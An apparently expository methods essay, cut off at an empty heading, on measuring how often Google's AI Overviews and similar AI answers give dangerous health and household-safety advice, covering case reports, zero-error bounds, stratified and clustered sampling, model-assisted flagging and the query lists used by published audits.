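Few cases outside medicine are well documented, and several of those involve other products. In the clearest case involving household chemicals, an AI Overview recommended cleaning a washing machine with chlorine bleach and vinegar. The expanded answer gave instructions to use them one after the other, but IFLScience criticised it for not warning strongly against combining them, which produces poisonous chlorine gas.

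Amazon's voice assistant Alexa made a similar mistake in 2026. When asked how to remove black mould from a washing machine's door seal, it listed vinegar, bleach, baking soda and dish soap together, Android Authority reported. A reporter for WAKA's *What The Tech* asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot and Alexa Plus about the same problem. Only Alexa Plus suggested vinegar after recommending bleach. Asking every product the same question is a good start, but one question isn't enough to establish which is safest overall.

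The evidence on foraging is mostly about images. 404 Media's *Google Serving AI-Generated Images of Mushrooms Could Have 'Devastating Consequences'* describes AI-generated images in Google's results that looked nothing like the species people had searched for. These could mislead a forager, but they were not AI Overviews.

The most serious emergency case occurred in July 2025, when authorities around the Pacific issued tsunami warnings. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, repeatedly gave false information that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Social media users reported similar problems with AI Overviews, though Slashdot noted that one user had added "+ai" to the search to make an overview appear. Google had said in 2024 that it aims not to show overviews for hard news, where freshness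 matters. The forced overview is evidence that the system could produce a dangerous answer, but not that someone who typed an ordinary query would have seen it.

The charities' report also includes an overview that described a collaboration between the Lullaby Trust, which gives advice on safe sleep for babies, and Purflo, a company whose products conflict with that advice. The charity had never worked with Purflo and could find no page online that suggested otherwise. If no such page existed, the model invented the collaboration, although Google had written in 2024 that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate".

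There seem to be no published cases of comparable detail on electrical safety or food storage. This doesn't show that summaries on these subjects are safe, because few organisations check them. Staff at a liver disease charity know which answers about the disease are dangerous and have a reason to look for them, but few organisations do the same for advice about rewiring a socket or reheating rice.

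### What a case report can establish

A good case report shows that the error occurred and explains why it matters. The liver-test case does both well, because a charity and a newspaper reported the problem about a year apart and specialists explained how it could harm a patient. The case also suggests that the error persisted, though nobody published a record of the answers in between.

Case reports can't establish how common an error is, because the people who find errors choose what to search for and what to publish. Rosie Weatherley, who manages Mind's information content, asked her team to spend 20 minutes on searches that people with mental health problems tend to make. In the Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health*, she recalls that within two minutes Google had returned answers saying that starvation was healthy, to her, and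 that an imagined stalker was real, to a colleague. Finding such errors so quickly suggests that they were not extremely rare among these queries, but nobody can calculate a rate without the total number of searches.

A survey of organisations that find errors has the same limitation. In the Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025), 62 organisations responded, and nearly one in ten had evidence that misinformation had affected users. "Nearly half" is the share of organisations that reported misinformation, not the share of overviews that contained it. If 1% of the overviews on a topic were inaccurate, an organisation that had seen 69 of them would have about an even chance of having seen an error. If 10% were inaccurate, it would have about the same chance after seeing seven. The survey result fits either rate, depending on how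 much the organisations had searched.

Counts of cases are also a poor way to compare search engines. If two engines give dangerous answers equally often, but one handles 90% of searches and the other 10%, users will come across nine times as many dangerous answers on the first. Trends in these counts are just as hard to interpret, because more cases come to light when a newspaper is looking for them.

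Many reports also don't include the original page. Google suggested in 2024 that people who saw a suspicious screenshot should run the search themselves. But a different answer doesn't prove that the screenshot was fake, since overviews change between searches and Google may have removed the one shown. Others can check a case only if the finder saves the exact query, the time and place, the full text and the links.

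### From cases to test queries

Cases are most useful to an auditor as hypotheses about which kinds of queries are risky. The queries in the last column are invented.

| Reported case | Hypothesis | Queries to try |
|---|---|---|
| Liver blood tests | Summaries give one normal range and omit that a normal result may not rule out disease | "normal creatinine range" |
| Pancreatic cancer diet | General healthy-eating advice replaces advice for people who need to keep their weight up | "what to eat with cystic fibrosis" |
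| Pap test | Summaries present a familiar test as one for a related disease | "ovarian cancer symptoms and tests" |
| "I'm being spied on" | Summaries accept a belief that may be a delusion | "neighbours are poisoning my food" |
| Bleach and vinegar | Summaries list products without warning against mixing them | "remove limescale and mould from toilet" |
| Tsunami warnings | Summaries give outdated information during an emergency | "is the flood warning still in force" |

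The published queries are a poor sample for estimating the error rate. Before publication, they overstate it because somebody selected them for their wrong answers. Afterwards, they may understate it because Google has had a reason to fix them. Auditors can still use them to test whether Google fixed the underlying problem. If an auditor found dangerous errors in 1 of 20 published queries but in 6 of 20 close rewordings, that would suggest Google had fixed only particular phrases.

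## Estimating how often rare dangerous errors occur

Case reports show that dangerous errors happen. To estimate how often they happen, an auditor draws queries at random from a fixed list, saves the summaries and counts the errors. If dangerous errors are rare, most samples will contain few or none, so the auditor needs to know how much they can conclude from a run of good answers.

### No errors in 300 answers

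Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly selected summaries and finds no dangerous errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If 1% of summaries contained a dangerous error, each summary in the sample would have a 99% chance of being safe, and all 300 would be safe about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the rate were 2%, this would happen only 0.2% of the time. Statisticians conventionally use a 5% cutoff, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%.

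The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n clean results, the upper limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. No series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

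Finding no errors in a sample doesn't rule out an increase in the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) repeats an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who popularised the rule of three in 1983. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The upper limit on the new dye's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's known risk.

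An auditor who finds no dangerous errors in 300 answers should report only that the audit can't rule out a rate of 1%, because the upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. Drug safety specialists use the rule in the same way for side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating a side effect's frequency from reports that doctors and patients submit voluntarily. Case reports about AI Overviews are a poor basis for estimating error rates for the same reason.

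### How many answers are enough

An auditor can use the same arithmetic to plan the sample size. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the figures below for safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| True error rate | Chance that 520 answers contain no error | Answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
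|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A sample of 520 is therefore good at revealing errors that occur once in 100 answers but nearly useless for errors that occur once in 10,000. Kaur also examines how well a sample with no errors distinguishes between two possible error rates. Finding no errors in 520 answers is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%.

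Measuring a change takes more data than finding one error. By Kaur's calculation, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% needs 3,679 answers from before the change and 3,679 from after. Few outside audits that rely on human readers could check that many answers, so a claim that Google's health answers have become safer or more dangerous should include the sample sizes.

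Once an auditor finds any errors, the rule of three no longer applies, but the uncertainty is still large. Five dangerous errors in 1,000 answers give an estimated rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.16% to 1.16%.

All these calculations assume the auditor sampled at random from the queries of interest. An auditor who finds no dangerous errors in 3,000 answers to queries such as "what is warfarin" learns nothing about queries that combine warfarin with another drug. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking the test queries to real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on the error rate in real use, because the errors could all be on queries the test left out.

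### One in 7 million

In 2024, Google reported fewer than one policy violation per 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Google defined a violation as an overview with information that was "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", so the figure includes obscenity as well as danger. Each unique query counts once, however many people type it, so a single dangerous answer to a very common question would hardly affect the figure.

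The word "found" is the hardest to interpret. The post doesn't give the number of violations, the period covered or the method used to find them. The same paragraph describes how Google monitors feedback and external reports. If the violations came from those reports, every bad overview that went unreported was counted as clean. If Google's staff reviewed a random sample instead, the figure would be much stronger evidence, but the sample would have had to be enormous.

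To confirm the rate by testing, an outside auditor would need about 21 million overviews with no dangerous errors (three times 7 million). *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits Littlewood and Strigini (1993) with the point that it takes very many trials to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing. Xu and colleagues saw an AI Overview for 13.7% of their queries, and at that frequency the auditor would have to send about 153 million unique queries. Sending one a second would take almost five years. Reading the 21 million overviews at one a minute would take a full-time employee nearly 200 years.

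Showing that the rate is wrong would be much easier. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 unique queries at random from those that bring up an overview. If the true rate is 1 in 7 million, the chance of finding even one violation is about 0.14%. A single confirmed violation would therefore be strong evidence against the figure, provided Google agreed that the overview broke its policy. The errors the Guardian published can't serve this purpose because its reporters didn't draw their queries at random.

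### Checking more of the risky queries

Auditors don't expect errors to be spread evenly across queries. They can divide queries into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. One stratum might hold queries about drug combinations, poisoning and sick babies, and the other everything else. A stratum's traffic weight is its share of all searches.

In an invented example, routine queries make up 90% of traffic, and 0.1% of their answers contain a dangerous error. Risky queries make up the other 10%, with an error rate of 5%. The true overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. An auditor who takes half the sample from each group and divides total errors by total answers will get about 2.55%, more than four times the true rate. Even though every answer is judged correctly, the estimate is too high because risky queries make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the traffic.

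The remedy is to calculate a rate for each stratum and then combine the rates using the traffic weights. With weights W₁ and W₂ and observed rates p₁ and p₂, the estimate is

W₁p₁ + W₂p₂.

As Zuev (2013), in *Stratified Random Sampling*, proves, an estimate of this kind is right on average however the auditor divides the sample. The division does affect its variance, a measure of how much the estimate would move from one sample to the next. When each sample is a small part of its stratum, the variance is approximately

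W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers checked. The square root of the variance is the standard error. In a large sample, the estimate falls within two standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time.

With 2,000 answers to check, the auditor in the example has these options:

| Routine answers | Risky answers | Errors expected | Standard error, in percentage points |
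|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 200 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 1,132 | 868 | 45 | 0.11 |

The first row divides the sample in proportion to traffic. Checking far more risky answers than their share of traffic reduces the standard error by a third, and a sample proportional to traffic would need about 4,400 answers to match that. The last row shows the best possible split, known as Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's sample proportional to its weight times the square root of p(1 − p), a measure of how much the answers in that stratum vary. Auditors don't know the error rates, p, in advance, but a rough guess is enough because the half-and-half split is almost as good as the best one.

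Oversampling can make the estimate of the overall error rate look more certain than it is. If an auditor checks 1,000 routine answers and their true error rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no errors. The variance formula then gives zero for the routine stratum, which has 90% of the traffic, as though its error rate were known exactly. By the rule of three, that rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would add 0.27 percentage points to the overall rate, and a careful auditor would report this possibility.

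Pinterest uses a more elaborate version of this method every day to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from a separate model. The company then weights each item to cancel out its higher or lower chance of selection. Using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

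Relying too heavily on the score to choose the sample can make the estimate less precise. In the Pinterest team's simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did. With very heavy use, low-scoring items rarely enter the sample, and those that do get such large weights that a single violation among them can change the estimate substantially. The system also keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, because weighting can't correct for items that could never be sampled.

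### Ten wordings of one question

An auditor who words each query ten ways gets ten times as many answers, but the ten answers to each query form what statisticians call a cluster and are not independent tests. If the summary for "ibuprofen for back pain while on warfarin" leaves out the bleeding risk, the summary for "can I take ibuprofen for my back if I'm on warfarin" probably does too.

The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance. For clusters of m answers, it is 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation within a cluster. When r is 0, different wordings of a query behave like unrelated queries, but when r is 1, their answers are all right or all wrong together, so extra wordings add no information. In a hypothetical audit with 100 queries, ten wordings of each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 182 independent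 ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect. In this example, that makes it about 2.3 times as wide.

Correlations of this size do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in answers based on web sources, put 120 prompts to four models, five times each. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers. Dangerous errors may be more or less clustered than names, so an auditor has to estimate r from the audit's own data. Repeated answers to the same wording also form clusters.

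Clustering also weakens the evidence from an audit that finds no dangerous errors. If all 1,000 answers in the invented audit were safe, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.3%. Replacing 1,000 with the effective sample size of 182 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, but both methods raise the limit.

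The auditor can avoid much of the loss by using more queries with fewer wordings each. The same 1,000 answers, collected as 500 queries with two wordings each, would have a design effect of 1.5 and be equivalent to about 667 independent answers. Ten wordings per query are still useful for learning how wording affects the answer, but adding queries improves an estimate of the overall rate more than adding wordings does.

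Queries can also be clustered by source. If an auditor takes 1,000 queries from the helplines of five charities, each charity's queries may resemble one another, and the sample has only five independent sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes this point about AI benchmarks, which often draw on between 2 and 10 sources. With so few clusters, the usual corrections make the results look more precise than they are. A small pilot doesn't solve this, because it usually has too few queries to estimate the correlation between queries from the same source well.

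Unclear units can make a published rate impossible to interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. The rate per prompt was 1.2%, but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. An audit of AI Overviews that tests several wordings of each query should publish both the number of queries that produced a harmful response and the total number of harmful responses.

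Some survey planners multiply the design effect by a second penalty, for unequal weights. Rhoda (2023) gives it in slides on vaccination surveys as 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. The penalty suits weights that are unrelated to where the errors are, so auditors who oversample risky queries should use the stratified formula instead. The half-and-half sample above has less than half the variance of a simple random sample, but its penalty would be 1.64, which implies an effective sample size 39% smaller.

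### Reading what the model did not flag

Clinicians' time is expensive, so an auditor may first have a language model read every answer and flag those that look dangerous. In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 answers, the model flags 500, and clinicians confirm that 100 of these are dangerous. Counting every flagged answer as an error would give a rate of 5%, but 400 of those are false alarms. The confirmed errors alone would give 1%, which is too low if the model missed any dangerous answers.

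False alarms distort the measured error rate most when errors are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of all its flags will be false. In 10,000 answers, that would be about 10 real errors and 10 false alarms, so the measured rate could be nearly double the true one.

To estimate the missed errors, the clinicians also read a random 500 of the 9,500 answers that the model didn't flag, and they find 1 dangerous error. Each answer they read stands for 19, so the estimate is 19 missed errors. The total is 119, or 1.19%. (An auditor can also adjust the model's own count for its known error rates, which is a matter of how to grade answers.)

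The figure of 19 rests on a single answer. The estimate would have been 0 if the clinicians had found no errors and 38 if they had found two. The 95% interval for 1 error in 500 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. For 9,500 answers, that means between 1 missed error (the one they found) and about 105. The overall rate could therefore be between about 1.0% and 2.1%, and the model may have caught nearly all the dangerous errors or fewer than half of them. Even if it had missed 60, the clinicians would have had about a 17% chance of finding at most one.

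Reading more unflagged answers would narrow the range. If the clinicians read 2,000 and found 4 errors, the estimate would still be 19, but the interval would shrink to roughly 5 to 49.

The sample of unflagged answers also has to be random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what the checked answers alone establish from what random selection adds. In the invented audit, the clinicians read 1,000 answers and found 101 errors. Without random selection, the other 9,000 could all be safe or all be dangerous, so the overall error rate could be anywhere between 1% and 91%.

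A rate can be too low if it leaves out cases the model was unsure about. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used software to look for security weaknesses in add-ons for AI agents and reported a rate of 26.1%. That rate left out the add-ons the software was unsure about. When people checked 50 of these by hand, 22 (44%) had real weaknesses. Counting 44% of all the unsure cases would raise the rate to about 27.8%, and counting all of them would raise it to 29.9%.

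The auditor could group the unflagged answers by the model's score and read more from the groups whose scores are least certain. This can save work, but it is risky if the model is confidently wrong. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such rules on 19 question-answering systems, using human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer. For one system, the automatic grader was almost certain about the top-scoring group of answers, so the rule cut the number of them that people would check from 25 to 5. But people had found support for only 77% of that group, and the mean squared error of the overall estimate was 72% higher than when every group was checked in proportion to its size.

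For another system, the same rule halved the error, and it helped for 13 of the 19 systems. Liu and colleagues still recommend starting with proportional checking within score groups, because an evaluator can't know beforehand whether the rule will help. This advice suits health audits because a model that overlooks a missing warning may rate the answer as perfectly safe. Clinicians should therefore read a fair number of the answers with the best scores.

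### The missing traffic weights

Pinterest can weight its sample by views because it has the logs. Google has the equivalent data for searches and said in its 2024 blog post that it ran tests on a proportion of search traffic before launch, but it didn't publish an error rate from them. Outsiders can measure the error rate in each stratum, but they can't calculate the overall rate because they can't see what share of searches each stratum receives.

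User complaints are a poor guide to how often people see dangerous errors. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and how much rule-breaking content people saw. Google Trends, which shows how interest in a search term changes over time, is more useful for judging how often people ask a question. Google cited it as evidence that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. But Trends gives relative popularity instead of counts, and it has too little data on many rare queries. Google's keyword tool for advertisers estimates monthly searches, but often gives only a broad range for a group of similar wordings. Autocomplete suggestions indicate that people type a query, but not how often.

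An auditor can also publish the error rate for each stratum and show how the overall rate depends on the weights. With the invented error rates of 5% for risky queries and 0.1% for the rest, the overall rate is 0.2% if risky queries make up 2% of traffic, 0.59% if they make up 10%, and 1.57% if they make up 30%. This range is much wider than the sampling error of an audit with 2,000 answers, so better traffic data would improve the estimate more than auditing more answers would.

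To estimate the rate per summary shown, auditors also have to weight each stratum by its share of summaries, which depends on both its traffic and its trigger rate (how often its queries produce a summary). Suppose risky queries make up 10% of searches, and summaries appear for 20% of risky queries and 40% of routine ones. Risky queries then account for only 5.3% of summaries, and the rate per summary is 0.36% instead of 0.59%. Auditors can measure trigger rates themselves, without relying on Google.

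An auditor can sometimes compare two search engines without knowing the exact weights. If one engine has a lower error rate than the other in every stratum, it has the lower overall rate under any weights that apply to both. If each engine does better in some strata, the auditor can calculate the weights at which the ranking changes. Suppose the first engine has error rates of 0.1% on routine queries and 5% on risky ones, while the second has rates of 0.4% and 2%. The first engine is safer overall only if risky queries make up less than about 9% of the traffic.

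## Audits that use queries people have typed

Outsiders can't draw a random sample from Google's logs, but they can take queries from other records of what people search for, as two large audits of AI Overviews did. Hu and colleagues used an old Bing log and found an overview for 84% of their queries, while Xu and colleagues used Google's list of trending searches and found one for 13.7%. Most of this gap comes from the choice of queries.

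### From 10.4 million queries to 1,508

Hu and colleagues started with ORCAS, a public collection of 10.4 million distinct queries from Bing. They kept those containing "baby", "babies", "pregnant" or "pregnancy", then dropped any with fewer than three words and removed near-duplicates, which left 15,500. They then used a language model to remove queries on other subjects, such as animals, celebrities and baby carrots, leaving 9,516. The model's labels had matched the researchers' on all 50 queries used to check it. By the rule of three, this is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%.

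The next filter, which had the largest effect on the results, kept only queries that began with a question word. Of the 9,516 queries, 1,850 (19%) did. This filter would exclude "Zoloft while pregnant", a drug-safety query that the researchers gave the model as an example of a relevant one. From the remaining questions, they sampled up to 100 of each type for each topic, which produced 1,037 queries. The types were yes/no questions, "how to", "how long" or "how many", "when", "why", and a group for "what", "who" and "where".

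The other 471 queries came from an experiment on wording. Hu and colleagues took 157 yes/no questions and prepared a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" They describe all 1,508 queries as real, but at least 314 are their own rewordings. They sent the full set to Google on April 8 and 9, 2025.

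### When two answers on a page disagree

A featured snippet appeared for 32.5% of the queries, and 322 pages showed both a snippet and an AI Overview. Three coders compared the two answers on each page. In a trial on 100 pairs, their agreement was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is acceptable but not high, because coders often have to use judgment to decide whether two pieces of advice conflict.

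The coders found a conflict on 32.3% of the pages, or about 104:

- On about 60 pages, the numbers differed. One answer gave baby acne a few weeks or months to clear up, and the other gave it a few days to a couple of weeks.
- On about 38, the answers differed in their conditions, their account of the risks or their relevance. An overview described pacifiers as generally safe for sleeping babies, while the snippet advised waiting until breastfed babies were three or four weeks old and feeding well.
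- On about 6, the answers were direct opposites. For a question about eating feta in pregnancy, the overview warned that it could be unsafe, and the snippet included it in a list of safe foods.

When two answers conflict, at least one of them is false, incomplete or irrelevant. In the pacifier case, either the overview left out a condition that matters or the snippet added one that doesn't. Comparing the answers doesn't reveal which one is at fault, because the coders checked them against each other and not against medical guidelines.

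Some conflicts involve no false statement. For a query about when babies can start eating cereal, the overview gave about six months, while the snippet listed cereal among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months. Both statements can be true, but the snippet doesn't answer the question.

The conflicts imply that, on these 322 pages, the share of deficient overviews and the share of deficient snippets add up to at least 32.3%. If a clinician found problems in 10% of the snippets, at least 22.3% of the overviews would have to be deficient. Without such a check, every overview could still be right. When an overview and a snippet agree, both may be repeating the same mistake.

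The rate also depends on the mix of questions, since numbers conflicted on 57% of the pages for "when" questions and on none of the pages for the positively worded safety questions. Readers who skim face more conflicts too. When the coders compared only the text that Google had highlighted, the rate rose to 40.7%. In one answer about brie, Google highlighted the description of the cheeses but not the words "should avoid".

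Some of the conflicts may reflect differences between national guidelines. The searches came from New York, but the website of Britain's National Health Service was the second most cited health site in the overviews. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Few warnings and no clear slant

Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets contained a safeguard cue. Most of the cues in the overviews were explicit statements that consulting a professional was important or necessary, and the rest mentioned it as an option. Explicit cues appeared in 13% to 21% of overviews for questions about whether something was safe, depending on the wording, and in no more than 9% for any other type of question.

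These figures are not error rates because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has established which queries need a safeguard cue. An answer about how long baby acne lasts, for example, may not need one. It would be more useful to measure how often cues appear in answers to queries that clinicians had decided in advance needed a warning. The coders agreed closely on cues (0.84), but they tested this on only 30 answers, about three of which contained a cue if the sample was typical.

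The audit also tested whether overviews tell people what they seem to want to hear. For 118 of the 157 questions, all three versions produced an overview, and the coders classed each overview as mainly positive, neutral or negative about the food, drug or activity. The tone of the answers did not vary significantly with the tone of the questions (p = 0.08). This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest effect. The test treated the 354 answers as unrelated, which made it less sensitive than a direct comparison of the three versions of each question. Tone is also a crude measure, because two negative answers can give different advice.

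Wording did affect how often overviews and snippets appeared. Overviews appeared for 76% of the positive versions and 87% of the negative ones. Snippets appeared for 25% of the neutral versions and 48% of the negative ones.

### Overviews that Google generated and hid

The code of the results pages contained another 157 overviews that users could not see. (The number of reworded questions also happens to be 157.) Some of these pages displayed a notice that no overview was available, and others had no notice. Google had therefore generated an overview for about 95% of the queries and hidden 11% of those overviews.

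The coders rated 16% of the hidden overviews as having low relevance to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Where a snippet was also present, 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. This suggests that Google checks overviews after generating them and withholds some of the bad ones, though Hu and colleagues could not observe why any overview was hidden.

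An auditor whose software reads the code without checking what is visible would overstate both how often overviews appear and how bad they are. But the hidden overviews are useful evidence about how the system works. If Google's check failed or Google relaxed it, users would see some of these answers.

### 55,393 trending queries

Every day for 40 days, Xu and colleagues' software exported Google's public list of trending US searches in 19 categories and submitted each query to Google. Many queries trended more than once, so the 55,393 submissions included only 32,608 different queries.

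An overview appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. The rate was 84% for queries starting with "how", 73% for "why" and 40% for "did". Among queries that were not questions, the rate was 3.4% for those with two words and 38.7% for those with six or more. Overviews appeared for 46% of queries about hobbies and leisure and 7.5% of those about politics.

The software that checked the overviews used a language model. Of the 98,020 claims it checked, the cited pages did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. These make up the 11.0% of claims without support. The model's verdict matched the human reviewers' verdict for 98 of 100 claims.

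The 11.0% could be too high because the software did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social media sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. (Studies with other queries and checking methods have reported quite different rates.)

For health and safety, the software's omissions are the more serious problem. It instructed the model to omit "advice, instructions, recommendations to the reader", because they are not factual claims. Suppose an overview for a carbon monoxide alarm contained the sentences "Dust can set off an alarm" and "Open a window and wait to see if it stops". The software would check the first sentence but skip the second, which is the dangerous one. In a sample of 100 overviews, the model produced 1,379 claims but also missed 273 facts it should have extracted.

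### Only 74 overviews about health

Only 278 of the 55,393 queries (0.5%) were in the health category, and 74 of them (26.6%) produced an overview. Even if these 278 queries were a random sample of trending health searches, the 95% interval for the trigger rate would run from about 22% to 32%. The 94.8% support rate for health claims comes from the same overviews and doesn't cover the advice in them.

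Even an audit this large can therefore reveal little about health. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) took 3,611 health questions, 13 times as many, from a medical benchmark instead of a record of searches. The trending data cover household safety even less well, because none of the 19 categories is devoted to it.

### Why trigger rates range from 14% to 84%

Other researchers have measured trigger rates with different kinds of lists. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the searches of 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app that tracked their browsing. Pew collected 68,879 different searches from March 2025 and ran them again in April. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) took 12,000 queries from nine collections of real searches, including sets about Covid and Amazon shopping, and ran them in both 2024 and 2025. *What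 Triggers AI Overviews?*, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, covers 146 million results pages for keywords in the company's own database.

These are the shares of queries that produced an AI Overview:

| Study | Source of queries | Collected | All queries | Questions | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% | 64.7% | 26.6% |
| Pew Research Center | Tracked panel | April 2025 | 18% | 60% | – |
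| Ahrefs | Marketing keywords | September 2025 | 21% | – | 43% |
| Aral and colleagues, United States | Nine query collections | 2025 | 67% | – | – |
| Aral and colleagues, worldwide | Nine query collections | 2025 | – | 60% | 58% |
| Hu and colleagues | Baby and pregnancy questions from a Bing log | April 2025 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Overall trigger rates for the United States vary widely, even within 2025, but the rates for questions are much closer together. Most queries people type are not questions. Only 7.6% of Xu and colleagues' queries were, and about 9% of queries in ORCAS begin with one of eight common question words. Xu and colleagues' trigger rate was 64.7% for questions and 13.7% overall. If half of their queries had been questions, and each kind had kept its own trigger rate, the overall rate would have been 37%. Hu and colleagues kept only questions, so a high rate was almost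 guaranteed.

The remaining gap between 64.7% and 84% is probably due more to subject. Advice about babies changes slowly, while trending questions are often about a match or a news story. The choice of list also matters within one subject. In the health column, the trigger rate was 43% for health keywords but 26.6% for trending health queries. Weighting can change the rate too. In a study of 160 queries by Northwestern University's Medill Spiegel Research Center, it rose from 43% to 69% after the researchers weighted the queries by how often people search with each kind of intent.

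An audit's results also depend on when it is run. Aral and colleagues' study is the best evidence for this because it used the same queries both times. In the United States, the share of queries that triggered an AI overview rose from 42% to 67% in a year. For Covid queries, it rose from 1% to 66%, and overviews on Covid showed references only half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects. Aral and colleagues link the Covid increase to President Trump's reversal of federal policy on online misinformation in January 2025. Their data show that the change came from Google rather than from how people searched, but two snapshots a year apart can't establish when it happened or why.

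In September 2024, Hu and colleagues tested a separate set of 528 baby and pregnancy queries, drawn from a browsing panel and from a researcher who had recently become a mother. Snippets appeared for 71% to 74% of these queries, depending on the city, but for only 32.5% of the main set seven months later. Google may have cut back on snippets, or the main set may have contained a smaller share of queries that trigger them. The comparison can't separate these explanations because both the date and the queries changed.

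### What each list leaves out

Search companies rarely publish their logs because queries can identify the people who typed them. *ORCAS* (Craswell, Campos and colleagues, 2020) recounts that AOL released about 20 million queries in 2006 and withdrew them after some users were identified. To avoid the same problem, Craswell and colleagues included only queries that many different people had typed, though they don't disclose the threshold. This rule removes the rare, specific queries for which good material is scarcest.

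ORCAS has other gaps. The log ends in January 2020, so it contains nothing about Covid vaccines or any household product launched since. It covers only English speakers in the United States. A query also had to lead to a click on one of 3.2 million selected web pages, and the researchers discarded clicks after which the user quickly left the page. People who act on an answer they read on the results page, as they might in an emergency, leave no click. ORCAS also doesn't include the number of times people typed each query, although Craswell and colleagues point out that popular queries tend to be linked to more pages. An auditor could use the number of linked pages to weight queries very roughly by popularity.

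Trending lists are current, but they record surges rather than steady demand. Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) report in *GoogleTrendArchive* that Google lists a search when interest rises well above its predicted level. A query such as "carbon monoxide alarm beeping" never trends if the same number of people search for it every day, however large that number is. Hu and colleagues report that baby care and pregnancy account for only 0.05% of the 7.6 million surges in the archive. Sport makes up 50% to 80% of the top trends in most of the countries Urman and colleagues examined. Google also groups related searches in ways it doesn't explain.

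Keyword databases are much larger and cover queries that people search for regularly. Ahrefs' data include a safety category. According to Search Engine Journal, 31.0% of keywords in that category triggered an AI overview, compared with 44.1% of medical keywords. But Ahrefs assigns the categories with its own software, so outsiders can't easily check what counts as safety. These tools also serve marketers, who have little use for rare queries typed in a panic.

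Queries from a tracked panel come closest to what people really search for, including fragments, misspellings and searches that lead to no clicks. But panel members know they are being tracked and may make their most private searches on another device. The queries are also hard to share. Hu and colleagues could not publish their 528 queries because removing names would not have been enough to protect the people who typed them, so nobody else can repeat that part of the audit.

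### Queries for household safety and emergencies

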